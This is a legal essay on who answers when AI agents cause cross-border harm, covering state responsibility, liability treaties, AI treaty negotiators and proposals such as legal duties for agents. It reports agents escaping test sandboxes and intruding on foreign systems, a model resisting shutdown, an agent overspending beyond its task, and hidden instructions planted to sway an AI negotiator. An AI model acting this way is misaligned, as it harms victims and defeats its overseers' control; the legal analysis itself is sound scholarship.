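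If an American intelligence agency had done this, Australia could have attributed the act to the United States, but it would still have had difficulty proving a breach. *Two nodes of interaction* (2026), an EJIL: Talk! post by the lawyer Tsvetelina van Benthem, takes from the *Tallinn Manual 2.0* two ways of violating a state's sovereignty: infringing its territorial integrity, and interfering with or taking over functions that belong to government. Copying files from a health portal does not clearly do either. Some states, including Britain, also deny that sovereignty is itself a rule that a cyber operation can breach. Van Benthem also asks whether the rule requires intent, which nobody at OpenAI seems to have had.

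But the operator was OpenAI, and there is no sign that the American government directed, controlled or adopted what the company's agent did. Legally, therefore, the United States did not hack Australia. OpenAI has no duty to respect Australia's sovereignty, because that duty binds states, but it does have to answer under domestic law. Albanese raised the matter with OpenAI's chief executive, and Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Faces Another 'Rogue' Agent Incident* (2026) reports that he called the delay in telling Australia unacceptable. Australia also set up a task force to investigate.

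The result is different when a state's hackers use a private company's model. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected in September 2025 and disclosed that November. Anthropic assessed that a Chinese state-sponsored group had used Claude to attack other organisations. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China’s AI-Powered Anthropic Hack Is Just the Beginning* reports that there were more than thirty targets and that AI agents did up to 90% of the work.

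People intended the intrusions in this campaign, and the question is whether they were acting for China. If they were officers of a Chinese agency, the operation was China's, however much of it Claude performed. If they were private hackers, calling them "state-sponsored" is not enough to meet the *Nicaragua* test. A government could use Anthropic's assessment as evidence, but it does not settle whether they were officers or whether the test is met.

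The United States, where the developer is based, did not conduct the campaign either. The only claim against it would be that it failed to prevent people from using a company on its territory to harm others. That claim would be weak because the company found the operation and shut it down.

### The duty to prevent harm

The duty of due diligence goes back to the Corfu Channel case. In 1946 two British destroyers struck mines in the channel, inside Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. Britain never proved who had laid the mines, but the International Court of Justice held Albania responsible in 1949 because it had known about the minefield and warned nobody. The Court ruled that a state must not knowingly allow anyone to use its territory for acts contrary to the rights of other states, and it ordered Albania to pay £843,947.

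Britain had no direct proof that Albania knew about the mines. The Court refused to presume knowledge merely because the mines were in Albanian waters, but it let Britain rely on inference because the best evidence was in Albania, out of Britain's reach. Albania had kept a close watch on the strait, and its lookouts would have seen ships laying mines. Australia would be in much the same position as Britain if it tried to find out what American officials knew about a test inside OpenAI.

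The *Pulp Mills* judgment (2010) extended the duty to private industry. Uruguay had authorised two foreign companies to build mills on the river it shares with Argentina. The Court said a state must use all the means at its disposal to avoid significant damage to another state's environment. The state must adopt suitable rules, enforce them with some vigilance and monitor private operators as well as public ones. If a project might cause significant harm across a border, the state must also ensure that the risk is assessed beforehand. Argentina won only in part. Uruguay had failed to inform the two states' river commission in time, but the evidence did not show that it had been careless about pollution.

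The state's duty is to try to prevent harm, so harm alone does not prove a breach. A claimant has to look at what the state knew, could have done and did.

The two judgments differ on knowledge. Albania knew about a particular minefield, whereas under *Pulp Mills* a state should look for risks before anything has gone wrong. The *Tallinn Manual* is closer to *Corfu Channel*. Its experts thought that a state can be responsible for what it should have known, but most of them rejected a general duty to monitor networks or take preventive measures. If they are right, the American government probably did not breach any duty when OpenAI's agent entered the Australian site in June. According to OpenAI, one of its teams had noticed unauthorised internet access in late May, and the people handling a security incident in early July still did not understand what was happening. Officials in Washington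 are unlikely to have known more.

That excuse is weaker now. By the end of September the incidents at four developers were public, and the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) had written to Meta in August about weak safeguards and containment. A senator's letter does not show what the executive branch knew, but the United States would have difficulty arguing that the next escape was unforeseeable. It is less clear whether officials must know about a particular AI agent or only about this kind of risk. Requiring them to know about a particular agent would leave very little of the duty, since an agent can finish its work before anyone outside the company hears of it.

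How much a state could have done depends on its power over the people involved. The Court said in *Bosnian Genocide* that the duty to prevent varies with a state's capacity to influence events. The United States can inspect OpenAI's test environments, but Germany can't. *When AI Agents Attack* (Csernatoni and Pawlak, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, urges the European Union to monitor AI agents in real time and depend less on American frontier models. For now, the duty would be greatest for the few states that host the leading developers.

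The developers have largely identified the reasonable measures themselves. Anthropic believes its incidents would not have happened if it had isolated the tests from the internet as intended. OpenAI has promised more isolated test environments, tighter control of model weights and closer monitoring. A government that required none of these measures, and did not oblige companies to report an escape quickly, would struggle to show that it had done what it reasonably could. The Corfu Channel case also suggests a duty to warn. If American officials had learned of the Australian intrusion before Australia did and had stayed silent, their failure to warn would have been Australia's best argument.

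### Whether non-physical harm counts

Much of the law assumes that harm is physical, as it is with mines and polluted rivers. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on preventing transboundary harm cover only activities that risk causing harm "through their physical consequences", so they would not cover the copying of health data.

The *Tallinn Manual* instead sets the threshold at "serious adverse consequences", which need not involve damage to objects or injury to people. The Netherlands took a similar view in 2019. Britain, Israel and New Zealand have doubted that due diligence is a binding rule for cyber operations, and the United States has said there is too little state practice to support one. These four states can cite the United Nations expert reports of 2015 and 2021, which list the duty among voluntary norms. States that think the duty binds them reply that it is a general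 rule, and that nobody has to prove it again for each new technology.

The second position seems stronger insofar as Corfu stated the rule without limiting it to mines or ships. But a general rule still needs a threshold, as the 2026 incidents show. Thousands of unwanted edits to a programmers' wiki are a nuisance to its owner but hardly a serious injury to Germany. The Australian case is closer to the threshold and depends on what the agent copied. If the files held patients' details, Australia could argue that the consequences were serious even though nothing broke.

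### B's claim against A

B has less trouble on this point, because a blackout is physical by any standard. A also has authority over the company, which is on its territory. The main issue is therefore what A knew.

Suppose the company had already lost control of two AI agents that spring and had told A's regulator, which filed the reports and did nothing. B would have a good case against A. If the company had hidden both incidents, B would have to argue that A should have required reports, and A would reply that it had no duty to look for such incidents. Either way, A's position changes once B telephones to say that something in A is switching off B's power. If A could make the company stop its AI agent within the hour but waits until the next morning, A is responsible for that delay, even if it was blameless before the call.

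Even if a court found A's regulator negligent, B might recover very little of the cost of the substation, because it would have to show that proper action by A would have prevented the loss. In *Bosnian Genocide* the Court found that Serbia had breached its duty to prevent the genocide at Srebrenica but awarded no money for this, because it was not satisfied that the killings would have been averted if Serbia had tried.

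### Liability without fault

States removed most of these problems by treaty for damage caused by objects falling from space. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is "absolutely liable" for damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim's state does not have to prove negligence or show that the launch broke any rule.

The liability covers private launches too. A state counts as a launching state if it launches an object or procures its launch, or if the launch takes place from its territory or facility. If part of a SpaceX rocket launched from Florida falls on a house in Poland, Poland can claim compensation from the United States. If several states qualify, each is liable for the whole sum, and they settle the shares among themselves. Liability depends on fault only in orbit, where a state whose satellite hits another state's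 satellite pays if it, or someone it is responsible for, was at fault.

The main test of the Convention came in 1978, when *Cosmos 954*, a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris. Canada spent nearly C$14 million finding and removing the debris, and claimed about C$6.04 million from the Soviet Union. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. This was about half of the claim and a fifth of what Canada had spent.

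Canada also complained that the Soviet Union had not warned it of the re-entry and had been slow to answer questions about the reactor. Albanese's complaint about OpenAI is similar. A rule about paying for damage would not have given either government the warning it wanted.

The Space Liability Convention is an obvious model for a special liability regime for AI agents, and a similar treaty could cover private agents as well as state ones. B would then have to show only that the AI agent came from A and caused the blackout. A would be liable regardless of who gave the instructions, whether anyone could have controlled the agent, what A's regulator had read, or whether the company's actions surprised A. A state that expects to pay for damage has a reason to supervise its companies and require them to carry insurance, as the United States does with launch companies.

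The first difficulty is the definition of damage. The Convention covers death, injury, and loss of or damage to property, which would include a burnt-out transformer but probably not the copying of health data. *Cosmos 954* offers some help, because the debris hurt nobody and Canada claimed for the cost of the search and clean-up. Hugging Face's work after the intrusion was roughly similar, and a treaty on AI could expressly count the cost of investigating and rebuilding systems as damage.

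The launching state of an AI agent is much harder to identify than that of a space object. There are a few hundred orbital launches a year, from known sites, and a separate convention requires states to register the objects they put into orbit. The Soviet Union could not plausibly deny that the reactor in Canada was its own. An AI agent may use a model from one country, on a server in another, for a customer in a third. If the developer has published the weights, anyone can copy them without telling the developer or its government, and no register will list the copies. Even if B does not have to prove fault, it still has to find out whose AI agent it was. Hugging Face had its intruder's traces and still needed OpenAI to make the connection.

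The Convention handles uncertainty about launching states by making all of them liable, which would have odd results for AI. Under such a rule, the governments of the victims of the 2025 espionage campaign could have claimed compensation from the United States because Claude was American, even though Anthropic had stopped the attack and believed that China was behind it. The Convention reduces liability when the claimant's side caused the damage through gross negligence or on purpose, but a third party's malice is no defence. Few governments would accept liability for everything that foreign hackers might do with their companies' models.

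A narrower rule would avoid most of this. In the 2026 incidents, a handful of companies or their contractors were running unreleased models or models with weakened safeguards in their own exercises. They also had records, and Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for further cases. Tests like these resemble launches far more than the everyday use of a published model does. States could require developers to register them and accept absolute liability for any system that escapes, leaving misuse by customers to the rules on due diligence and attribution. B would then be compensated for its substation if the agent had escaped from a registered test in A, but if the agent was running on downloaded weights, B's claim would again depend on what A knew.

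## Whether an AI system can bind a state

A state can be responsible for a blackout that nobody in its government wanted, but it makes promises only through people it has chosen to make them.

Suppose that after the blackout, A and B negotiate a second treaty that would let each check what the other's AI agents have been doing. The draft has hundreds of clauses, and A's foreign ministry leaves the talks to an AI negotiator, which exchanges drafts with B's diplomats. Its instructions allow it to offer B the records of A's cyber command, but not to let inspectors onto military sites. In the fifth week, it accepts a clause that lets inspectors onto those sites.

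Treaty law determines whether A now has to open its bases. But the law of agency, a branch of private law, has dealt for much longer and in more detail with representatives who exceed their instructions.

### How one person binds another

The standard American account of agency law is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of case law that courts often follow. Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025) quotes its definition, which requires the principal to show that it wants the representative to act on its behalf and under its control, and the representative to agree.

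Suppose A's electricity company sends an engineer to buy transformers and tells her to spend no more than ten million. She has actual authority to do what she reasonably believes the company wants, based on what it has told her. This includes steps the job requires, such as paying for a safety test, even if nobody mentioned them. If she signs a contract for nine million, the company owes nine million.

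If she signs for twelve million, the company may still have to pay because of apparent authority, a rule that protects the seller. If the company introduced her as its head of purchasing and didn't mention the limit, the seller could reasonably believe she was allowed to sign. The belief has to come from something the company did, so the engineer cannot give herself apparent authority by claiming to have it.

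If she had neither kind of authority, the company can still approve the contract afterwards, which is called ratification. It has to approve the whole contract, and cannot keep the good price while rejecting the delivery date. (In treaty law, ratification means a state's formal consent to a treaty, usually one that it has already signed.)

The engineer in turn owes the company duties of loyalty, care and obedience to lawful instructions, and has to tell it what it would want to know. If she took a secret commission from the seller, the company could sue her. Outsiders can generally sue the company for harm she causes in the course of her work, and may be able to sue her too. Gabison and Xian (2025), in *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems*, add claims against the company for negligent selection, if it chose someone unfit, and negligent supervision, if it failed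 to monitor her.

### Why software is not a representative

A comment in the Restatement, which Kolt quotes, calls a computer program "not capable of acting as a principal or an agent" and treats programs as instruments of the people who use them. A representative has to be a person, meaning a human being, a government body or another entity that can hold rights and incur obligations, and software can do neither. Gabison and Xian add that current AI agents cannot give the consent that agency requires. *Agents Aren't Agents*, a paper submitted to a 2026 machine learning conference, points out that an AI agent has no assets or liberty to lose, so nobody can hold it liable for breaking its duties.

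None of these objections is about intelligence. A company has no mind, yet it can be a representative because the law lets it own property and owe duties. The Restatement's comment is also qualified by the words "at present", and Kolt cites scholars who would already go further. Samir Chopra and Laurence White, for example, treat agency as a matter of degree, with a stronger case for applying it as software becomes more autonomous. Some proposals to make AI agents answerable would remove part of the obstacle by giving them legal duties.

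Simon Chesterman objects that agency law stops being useful in the cases where AI causes the most trouble. A principal is not responsible for acts beyond its representative's actual or apparent authority. If the law treated an AI agent as a representative, its user could say that the agent had exceeded its authority, and the victim would be left with a claim against software. This seems to me the best reason for keeping the present rule, which treats the software as a tool and so gives its user no such excuse.

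Kolt accepts that AI agents are not legal representatives, but uses agency law as an "analytic lens." Agency law developed around the problems that arise when one person acts for another, and many of those problems also arise with AI agents.

### What agency law shows about AI agents

An employer usually knows less about the work than the person doing it, and Kolt finds the same gap between users and AI agents. Before the talks, A's foreign ministry cannot be sure that a model good at trade negotiations will also be good at inspection clauses. Afterwards, it may be unable to judge whether a concession was worth making. A human representative must report the important facts she knows, but Kolt notes that finding out what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports this accurately, is an open scientific question.

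Instructions also leave gaps. Kolt gives the example of an AI agent told to make $1 million on a retail website from an investment of $100,000, with no guidance on what to sell, to whom or how. Agency law requires a representative to interpret instructions as the principal would reasonably want, and sometimes to ask for clarification. A diplomat offered an excellent package with one forbidden clause, such as one allowing inspectors, would call the ministry. An AI negotiator might do the same, or it might treat the ban on inspectors as a preference to trade for something better.

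Under the Restatement, a representative can appoint a helper only if it reasonably believes that the principal consents, or in an emergency when it cannot reach the principal. AI agents can routinely start copies of themselves. A's negotiator might give the chapter on inspections to a copy, with a summary of its instructions that omits the ban. The copy would then give away the bases while following its own instructions exactly. Gabison and Xian would analyze the ministry's choice of the first AI agent under negligent selection, and that agent's choice of helpers more likely under negligent supervision.

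Loyalty is a problem even if the negotiator works as designed. *Agents Aren't Agents* describes how the company that trains a model, the one that hosts it and the one that builds a product on it all set rules for its behaviour, and how developers' instructions override users' for safety reasons. A's ministry ranks below all of these companies. If the developer is based in B, the negotiator's behaviour depends partly on a company that has to obey B's laws.

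The usual remedies for disloyalty, such as bonuses and lawsuits, are weak here because they do not influence software that has no interest in money. Kolt quotes Matthew Oliver's observation that a program made to care about its own resources would acquire the conflicts of interest that agency law tries to solve. Kolt wrote in 2025 that the problem with AI agents was often competence rather than motivation. That fits the security incidents of 2026 less well, since the models involved were competent enough to break into real companies and discounted evidence that they should stop.

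### Contracts made through machines

Private law already holds people to contracts made through automated systems, without making those systems their representatives. Under the *UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting* (2024), which the UN's trade law commission wrote for states to enact, a contract does not lose its validity merely because no human reviewed each step. The Model Law also treats an automated system's action as the action of the person who uses the system to take that action, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure.

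Under the Model Law, one side also cannot rely on an action of the other side's system if the other side could not reasonably have expected it and the first side knew, or should have known, that it was unexpected. If the electricity company's purchasing software offered a hundred times the normal price for a transformer, the seller could not hold the company to the offer.

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) shows how a tribunal can reach a similar result without special legislation. After a death in the family, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It told him he could apply for the reduction after buying a ticket, which contradicted another page of the site. The airline refused to pay and argued, in effect, that the chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The tribunal in British Columbia found that the chatbot was part of the airline's website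 and awarded Moffatt about C$650 in damages for negligent misrepresentation.

*Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) cites this case alongside *Mobley v. Workday* (2024), in which an American court allowed a claim that a vendor of AI screening tools had acted as an employer's agent. The alleged agent was the vendor, a company that can be sued, and the software remained its tool.

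Deciding whose knowledge counts can be harder. In *Quoine v. B2C2* (2020), a fault on a Singapore trading platform led a program to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The platform reversed the trades, arguing that the other side must have known they were a mistake. The majority of Singapore's Court of Appeal looked at what the programmer had known and believed when writing the program, and ruled against the platform. That approach works for a program with fixed rules, but no programmer wrote a rule that made A's negotiator accept the clause.

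State A can already owe money under contracts made through software. If its state-owned electricity company buys power from state B through trading programs, the contracts bind the company. But they are normally subject to some country's national law, so they are not treaties.

### The negotiator's clause under treaty law

Article 2 of the Vienna Convention defines full powers as a document designating "a person or persons" to represent a state. Article 7 also refers to a person, who either produces full powers or whom the states concerned evidently intended to treat as a representative without them. A state could issue a document naming an AI system as its negotiator, but on the ordinary meaning of these words the document would not be full powers.

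This is a sensible answer for now, since full powers identify exactly whom B can rely on. A model's name would not, because any number of instances can run under it, each with different instructions. A digital credential would identify the instance, but Blycha and colleagues point out that technical protocols can show that an AI agent had permission to act without showing under what legal authority, or whether anyone validly granted that authority.

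Under Article 8, a state can confirm an unauthorised act afterwards, much like ratification in private law. The article does not mention software, but it would be strange if a program could bind A when an unauthorised diplomat could not. The clause on military sites therefore does not bind A, and B can find this out by asking to see the negotiator's full powers.

A could still lose this protection. The International Law Commission, which drafted the Convention's text, thought that a state confirms an unauthorised act if it invokes the treaty or otherwise behaves as though the act were effective. If A sent its own inspectors into B under the new treaty, it would have trouble denying that it was bound by the clause that let B's inspectors in.

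More likely, the negotiator would write the text and a minister would sign it. A would then be bound even if the minister had not read the clause, because the minister had authority and the negotiator only drafted. The Convention does allow a state to plead error, but only about a fact or situation that it assumed to exist, and not if its own conduct contributed to the error. The *Temple of Preah Vihear* judgment (1962) shows the risk of delegating technical work. Siam had let French officers, who served the other side, map its border with Cambodia, and it accepted their map without objection. When Thailand, formerly Siam, later argued that the map was wrong, the International Court of Justice held that a state cannot plead an error that it could have avoided.

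States A and B could also agree to let their AI systems conclude some agreements. Article 11 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties allows states to express consent by signature, ratification and other listed methods, "or by any other means if so agreed". Officials with full powers could sign a framework treaty under which technical annexes take effect when both sides' systems accept the same text. The systems would then be the means by which A and B consent, as under the Model Law, and no one would have to decide whether software can be a representative.

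Article 47 becomes relevant under such a framework. If a representative ignores a specific limit on the authority to consent, the state can rely on that limit only if it told the other negotiating states beforehand. Applied by analogy to the AI negotiator, the rule reasonably puts the risk on A, which wrote the instructions and could have told B that military sites were excluded. But because the rule requires notice, B could hold A to a clause that B strongly suspected was a malfunction. The Model Law's rule on unexpected actions suits machines better, since their errors can be obvious to the other side even if no one has announced a limit. It is also unclear what should happen if B's diplomats got the negotiator to reveal its confidential instructions, since B would then know about the limit even though A never gave notice of it.

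State A has a simpler safeguard in Article 12, which lets a representative sign *ad referendum*, so the signature takes full effect only if the state confirms it. A could limit its AI negotiator to such provisional acceptance, and the ministry would then have to read the clause before it bound anyone.

### What would correspond to corruption

Article 50 lets a state invalidate its consent if another negotiating state procured it by corrupting the first state's representative, directly or indirectly. The International Law Commission chose the strong word "corruption" to exclude small courtesies and cover only acts calculated to have a substantial influence on the representative's willingness to conclude the treaty.

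A state could not bribe another state's AI negotiator with gifts, but it could influence the system in other ways. It could hide an instruction in a draft annex, invisible to human readers, telling the system to accept all remaining clauses. It could pay an employee of the developer to alter the model. Or it could get a copy of the same model and run ten thousand practice negotiations to find the wording that most reliably produces a concession.

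The hidden line and the altered model are both close to corruption, because B gets A's negotiator to serve B while A believes it is serving A. But if an official then signed the text, Article 50 would fit badly, since the official was honest and the negotiator was not a representative. A would do better to rely on Article 49, which covers a state induced to conclude a treaty by another negotiating state's fraud.

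The practice negotiations are a harder case. Diplomats routinely study their counterparts, and this is not considered corruption, but B could not rehearse against an exact copy of a human diplomat. One possible test is whether the wording would have worked as an argument on a competent person. A well-timed offer would pass, but a string of phrases that makes the model agree while meaning nothing to a human reader would fail, and would be much closer to the hidden line. The Convention does not contain this test, so A and B would have to write it into their framework treaty.

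A would at least have better evidence than in most bribery cases. It could keep the full record of the talks and rerun the negotiator without the suspicious passage to see whether it still accepted the clause. One rerun would prove little because, as Gabison and Xian note, such systems can behave differently between trials even with the same prompt, but several hundred could be persuasive.

### Albania's AI minister

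Albania has come closest to a real test of software holding public office. In September 2025 its prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that Diella, until then a digital assistant on the government's online portal, would be a minister and would make public tenders "100% incorruptible".

Diella, Albania's AI minister, has a much weaker legal position than its title suggests. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that the decree approving the 16-member cabinet did not list Diella, and that Article 2 of the decree made Prime Minister Edi Rama responsible for the virtual minister. Manila Bulletin's *Albania's leader appoints AI-generated minister to tackle corruption* (2025) reports similar wording in the decree that gave Rama his own mandate. According to CP24's report of the same title (2025), the president avoided calling the role a ministerial post,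 and the opposition's parliamentary leader considered Diella's ministerial status unconstitutional.

*Albania's AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (Semini, 2025) reports that the avatar, Diella, argued in a video played in parliament that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood". DW, however, reads Article 100 as requiring every cabinet member to be a natural person. In October 2025, DW found no evidence that Diella had a real decision-making role, and an IT specialist it interviewed called Diella "just a chatbot".

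A year later Rama still presented Diella as the minister for artificial intelligence. But Zëri's *Rama* (2026) reports that he told the UN General Assembly on 25 September that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision with public effect must have a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person who can be held to account. Eight days earlier, ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) had reported that the agency that developed Diella was under investigation for alleged bid-rigging. Whatever the investigation finds, the people such software depends on can take bribes, even if the software cannot.

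Diella, the AI system that Albania calls a minister, could not sign a treaty for the country. Even a human minister for AI would need full powers, a document authorizing someone to represent the state, and that document has to name a person.

The harder case would be a state that made an AI system its foreign minister. Article 7 lists the foreign minister by office, so the state could argue that whoever or whatever holds the office can bind it. Other governments would have good reason to refuse the signature. Under Article 46, a state can escape a treaty if its consent manifestly violated a fundamentally important rule of its own law on who may conclude treaties. Nigeria made this argument against Cameroon over a 1975 border declaration signed by Nigeria's head of state. The International Court of Justice rejected it in 2002, partly because states do not have to keep track of constitutional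 developments in other countries. Other governments could easily overlook a missing approval, but they would notice that a foreign minister was an AI system. If the state's constitution reserved the office for human beings, as Albania's does on DW's reading, the state would have a better argument than Nigeria had for disowning the treaty.

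## Proposals to make AI agents answerable

Rama's rule that a named person must answer for every official decision is close to the usual view that a person or a company should pay when an AI agent causes harm. Some lawyers doubt that this will be enough. They would give the AI agent its own legal duties, put it inside a company that victims can sue, or make it a legal person. These are all proposals for domestic law, so they affect A and B only indirectly.

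### Keeping people and companies answerable

California's AB 316, passed in 2025 and in force since January 2026, applies to any defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly harmed the plaintiff. The defendant may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The bill's author had in mind chatbots that coaxed children into self-harm or suicide, according to *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025).

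The law stops a company from arguing that its AI system acted by itself, but the company may still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the system would do. Liability often depends on whether the defendant could foresee the harm, and AI systems can behave in ways that their developers did not foresee, as the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 316* (2025) explains. CalMatters' *AB 316* (2025) notes that defendants can still bring evidence about foreseeability. A court could reply that the general type of failure was foreseeable even if the details were not. After the incidents at four developers in 2026, that reply would be hard to rebut if an AI agent escaped from another security test.

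The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they were not careless. It treats software as a product and the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. The victim has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but if the technology makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect that the victim has shown to be likely. Member states have to write the directive into their own law, and it covers products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed that date from 9 December.

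The directive would do little about the substation because it covers damage to natural persons (human beings), according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. If B were in the European Union, a family whose fridge burnt out in the blackout might have a claim, but the company that runs B's grid would not. Even the family's claim could fail if the AI agent had escaped from a test, since nobody had put that model on the market.

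Neither law settles how to divide the blame between a user and a developer. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, retells the story of a man who asked an AI agent to get him a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs. He could not pay, the organisers threatened to bar him, and he eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. Yao proposes that courts read the log of the exchange to find where the agent went beyond the task the user had authorised. An agent that does so without checking resembles an employee running a private errand in working hours, for which the employer may not have to pay. The victim could then turn to the developer under product liability.

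Logs are less help when several companies' agents work together. On the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's website, Srinivasan describes an agent that passes part of its task to another company's agent, which then uses a third company's agent. No human chose the combination, and such systems often keep no record of the messages between agents. AB 316 stops all three companies from blaming the AI but does not establish which of them pays. Srinivasan wants compulsory records of every handover and a rule on sharing liability, perhaps a presumption against the developer of the coordinating agent.

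Deven Desai and Mark Riedl, of the Georgia Institute of Technology, see little need for new rules modelled on human agents. According to The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026), they argue that the technical infrastructure around AI agents already constrains them, arguably more than the law constrains human representatives. They want developers to build AI agents that explain their plans before acting, so that users can catch mistakes. Arbel and colleagues report that Desai and Riedl would leave responsibility with humans and the firms that deploy AI agents. The incidents of 2026 count against the argument about infrastructure, since the barriers around the models failed at several developers, but they support leaving responsibility with humans and firms, because only the developers could repair those barriers.

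Arbel and colleagues reply with a comparison to Wal-Mart. If a Wal-Mart employee went on a killing spree and the law could punish only the company, the employee would be best placed to prevent the murders but would have no legal reason to do so. Wal-Mart can't read its employees' minds or watch them all day. The user of an AI agent is in a similar position, and constant supervision would defeat the purpose of having an agent.

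### Duties without rights

The comparison assumes that the AI agent broke a law, but no law currently applies to it. Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law and AI, a research organisation, wants developers to build AI agents that refuse illegal orders. In *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, O'Keefe (2025) concedes that telling an AI agent to follow the law is currently like telling a cow to do so, because the law imposes duties only on persons. O'Keefe proposes making AI agents "legal actors", which have legal duties but need not have any rights.

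A simpler option is for a court to ask whether a human who did the same thing as the AI agent would have broken the law. Some American statutes already use this comparison. Kolt (2026), in *Superintelligence and Law*, cites California and New York laws that refer to AI conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed it.

O'Keefe calls this the "fictive approach" and expects it to become less useful over time. It works for an AI agent that breaks into a substation alone, since a human hacker could do the same. It works much less well for an agent that talks to hundreds of people at once, knows almost exactly what its copies are thinking and then erases its own memory. It also fails for rules written specifically for AI, such as a law that forbade AI agents to copy themselves to outside servers, because humans can't do anything equivalent.

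The third reason matters more in practice. Some scholars want the user of an AI agent to be liable for its wrongs, as an employer is for an employee's. But an employer is liable in this way only if the employee committed a legal wrong, and an AI agent without duties cannot commit one.

Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, had already objected to a legal status made up only of obligations. Civil liability usually ends in an award of damages, which an AI agent that cannot own property could not pay. If a central fund paid instead, the scheme would be compulsory insurance and the AI agent's status would be a formality.

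This is right about compensation, but O'Keefe's proposal has a different aim. The duty gives developers a definite rule to train the AI agent to obey, and it gives courts a wrong for which they can make a company pay. The proposal adds to companies' liability rather than replacing it. If a developer ignores the duty when building the agent, nothing in the proposal makes the agent itself follow it.

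O'Keefe also admits that courts would need rules for deciding when several instances of a model are the same actor.

### Counting the AI agents

Arbel and colleagues distinguish two kinds of identity for AI agents. "Thin" identity connects an AI agent's act to a human or a company, much as banks have to know whose money they are moving. "Thick" identity picks out the AI agent itself as a lasting unit with coherent goals that a penalty can affect. Claims against companies need only thin identity, but any law that acts on the AI agent directly needs both.

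Suppose 1,000 instances of one model are running one night. Nine hundred work for ordinary customers, including a bank in country B. A company in country A is using the other 100 as a team to map networks, with one instance coordinating the rest. Instance 12 finds a password, saves it in a shared file and shuts down. Instance 40 reads the file, switches off country B's substation and shuts down too. Before dawn, the coordinator merges the team's notes into a new instance, then deletes the rest of the team and itself. In the morning, 901 instances are running, and none of them switched off the substation.

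If the weights are held responsible for the blackout, then all 901 instances share the blame, and a court that ordered the model withdrawn would also stop the bank's bookkeeping in B. This makes sense if training gave the model a tendency to act recklessly, because another team of instances would probably do the same next week. But weights also change. The developer may update them a little every month, and eventually the model that B complained about will no longer exist.

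There is some evidence that models take their copies into account when they act. Arbel and colleagues cite experiments by Palisade Research in which OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged its own shutdown in 79 of 100 initial runs. When the researchers told models that the computer held their only copy, those that already resisted shutdown did so more often. Arbel and colleagues infer that at least some models extend a kind of self-interest to their copies. The models may instead have reacted to the more dramatic wording.

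If each instance answers for itself, copy 40 is guilty but no longer exists. Copy 12, which supplied the password, may not have known what it was for, and it no longer exists either. The merged instance has their notes but did neither act. Worse, the rule would encourage the use of disposable copies. Suppose switching off the substation is worth 10 to whatever is pursuing the goal, the chance of getting caught is one half, and the fine is 30. The expected loss is 15, so a calculating AI agent leaves the substation alone. If the fine falls on a copy that has only 2 to lose, the expected loss is 1, and the agent switches the substation off.

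Treating the team as the unit fits this case best because its members shared a task, a file and presumably a budget. Arbel and colleagues explain why with the example of identical twins, Anna and Betty. If Anna always gets the blame for what Betty does, and Betty does not care about Anna, punishing Anna won't change Betty's behavior. If both twins are happy whenever either of them succeeds, one can take the punishment while the other carries on, so only punishing both will work. Whom the law punishes therefore has to depend on how the twins' goals are related, regardless of how many bodies are involved.

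Outsiders cannot see an AI system's goals, because two instances may behave alike while pursuing different ones, and researchers cannot yet reliably read a model's goals from its weights. It is also unclear which systems belong to the team. The team might have consulted another company's model for ten minutes, or a hostile web page might have redirected copy 40, so that it was no longer working for the team when it reached the substation.

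The right unit to hold answerable also depends on the purpose. Repairing a dangerous tendency requires changing the model's weights, and an investigator needs the instance's log. A penalty meant to deter has to affect whatever did the planning.

### A company run by AI agents

Arbel and colleagues propose a new legal entity, the "algorithmic corporation" or A-corp, to avoid the counting problem. Humans would own it and have to disclose their ownership, but AI agents would run it. Like an ordinary company, it could own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued.

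The A-corp differs in how it acts. Its owner gives a managing AI a secret digital key, and the manager issues limited permissions, called tokens, to the instances working for it. In the mapping team, copy 12 might have a token for reading public records and copy 40 a token for spending up to a hundred on software. A seller checks that the token is genuine and covers the purchase, without needing to know how many AI agents are involved. Afterwards, an investigator can trace the token to the A-corp and its human owners. The A-corp could not excuse itself by saying that a subordinate had exceeded its authority, because the law would not recognise the subordinate.

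Arbel and colleagues expect A-corps to become units with coherent goals by themselves. Whatever its goals, an AI agent needs computing power, and the A-corp holds the money to buy it. A manager that hands out keys carelessly may lose everything to instances with other goals, so A-corps with bad internal controls will tend to run out of money and disappear. Because AI agents need money for computing power, a fine would hurt even an agent that has no interest in money as such. This answers Chesterman's doubt that fines would influence systems not programmed to seek economic gain.

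The deterrent still depends on the AI agent expecting the fine. An AI agent that thinks it is in a simulation, as Anthropic's models apparently did in the 2026 incidents, has no reason to protect its A-corp's bank account.

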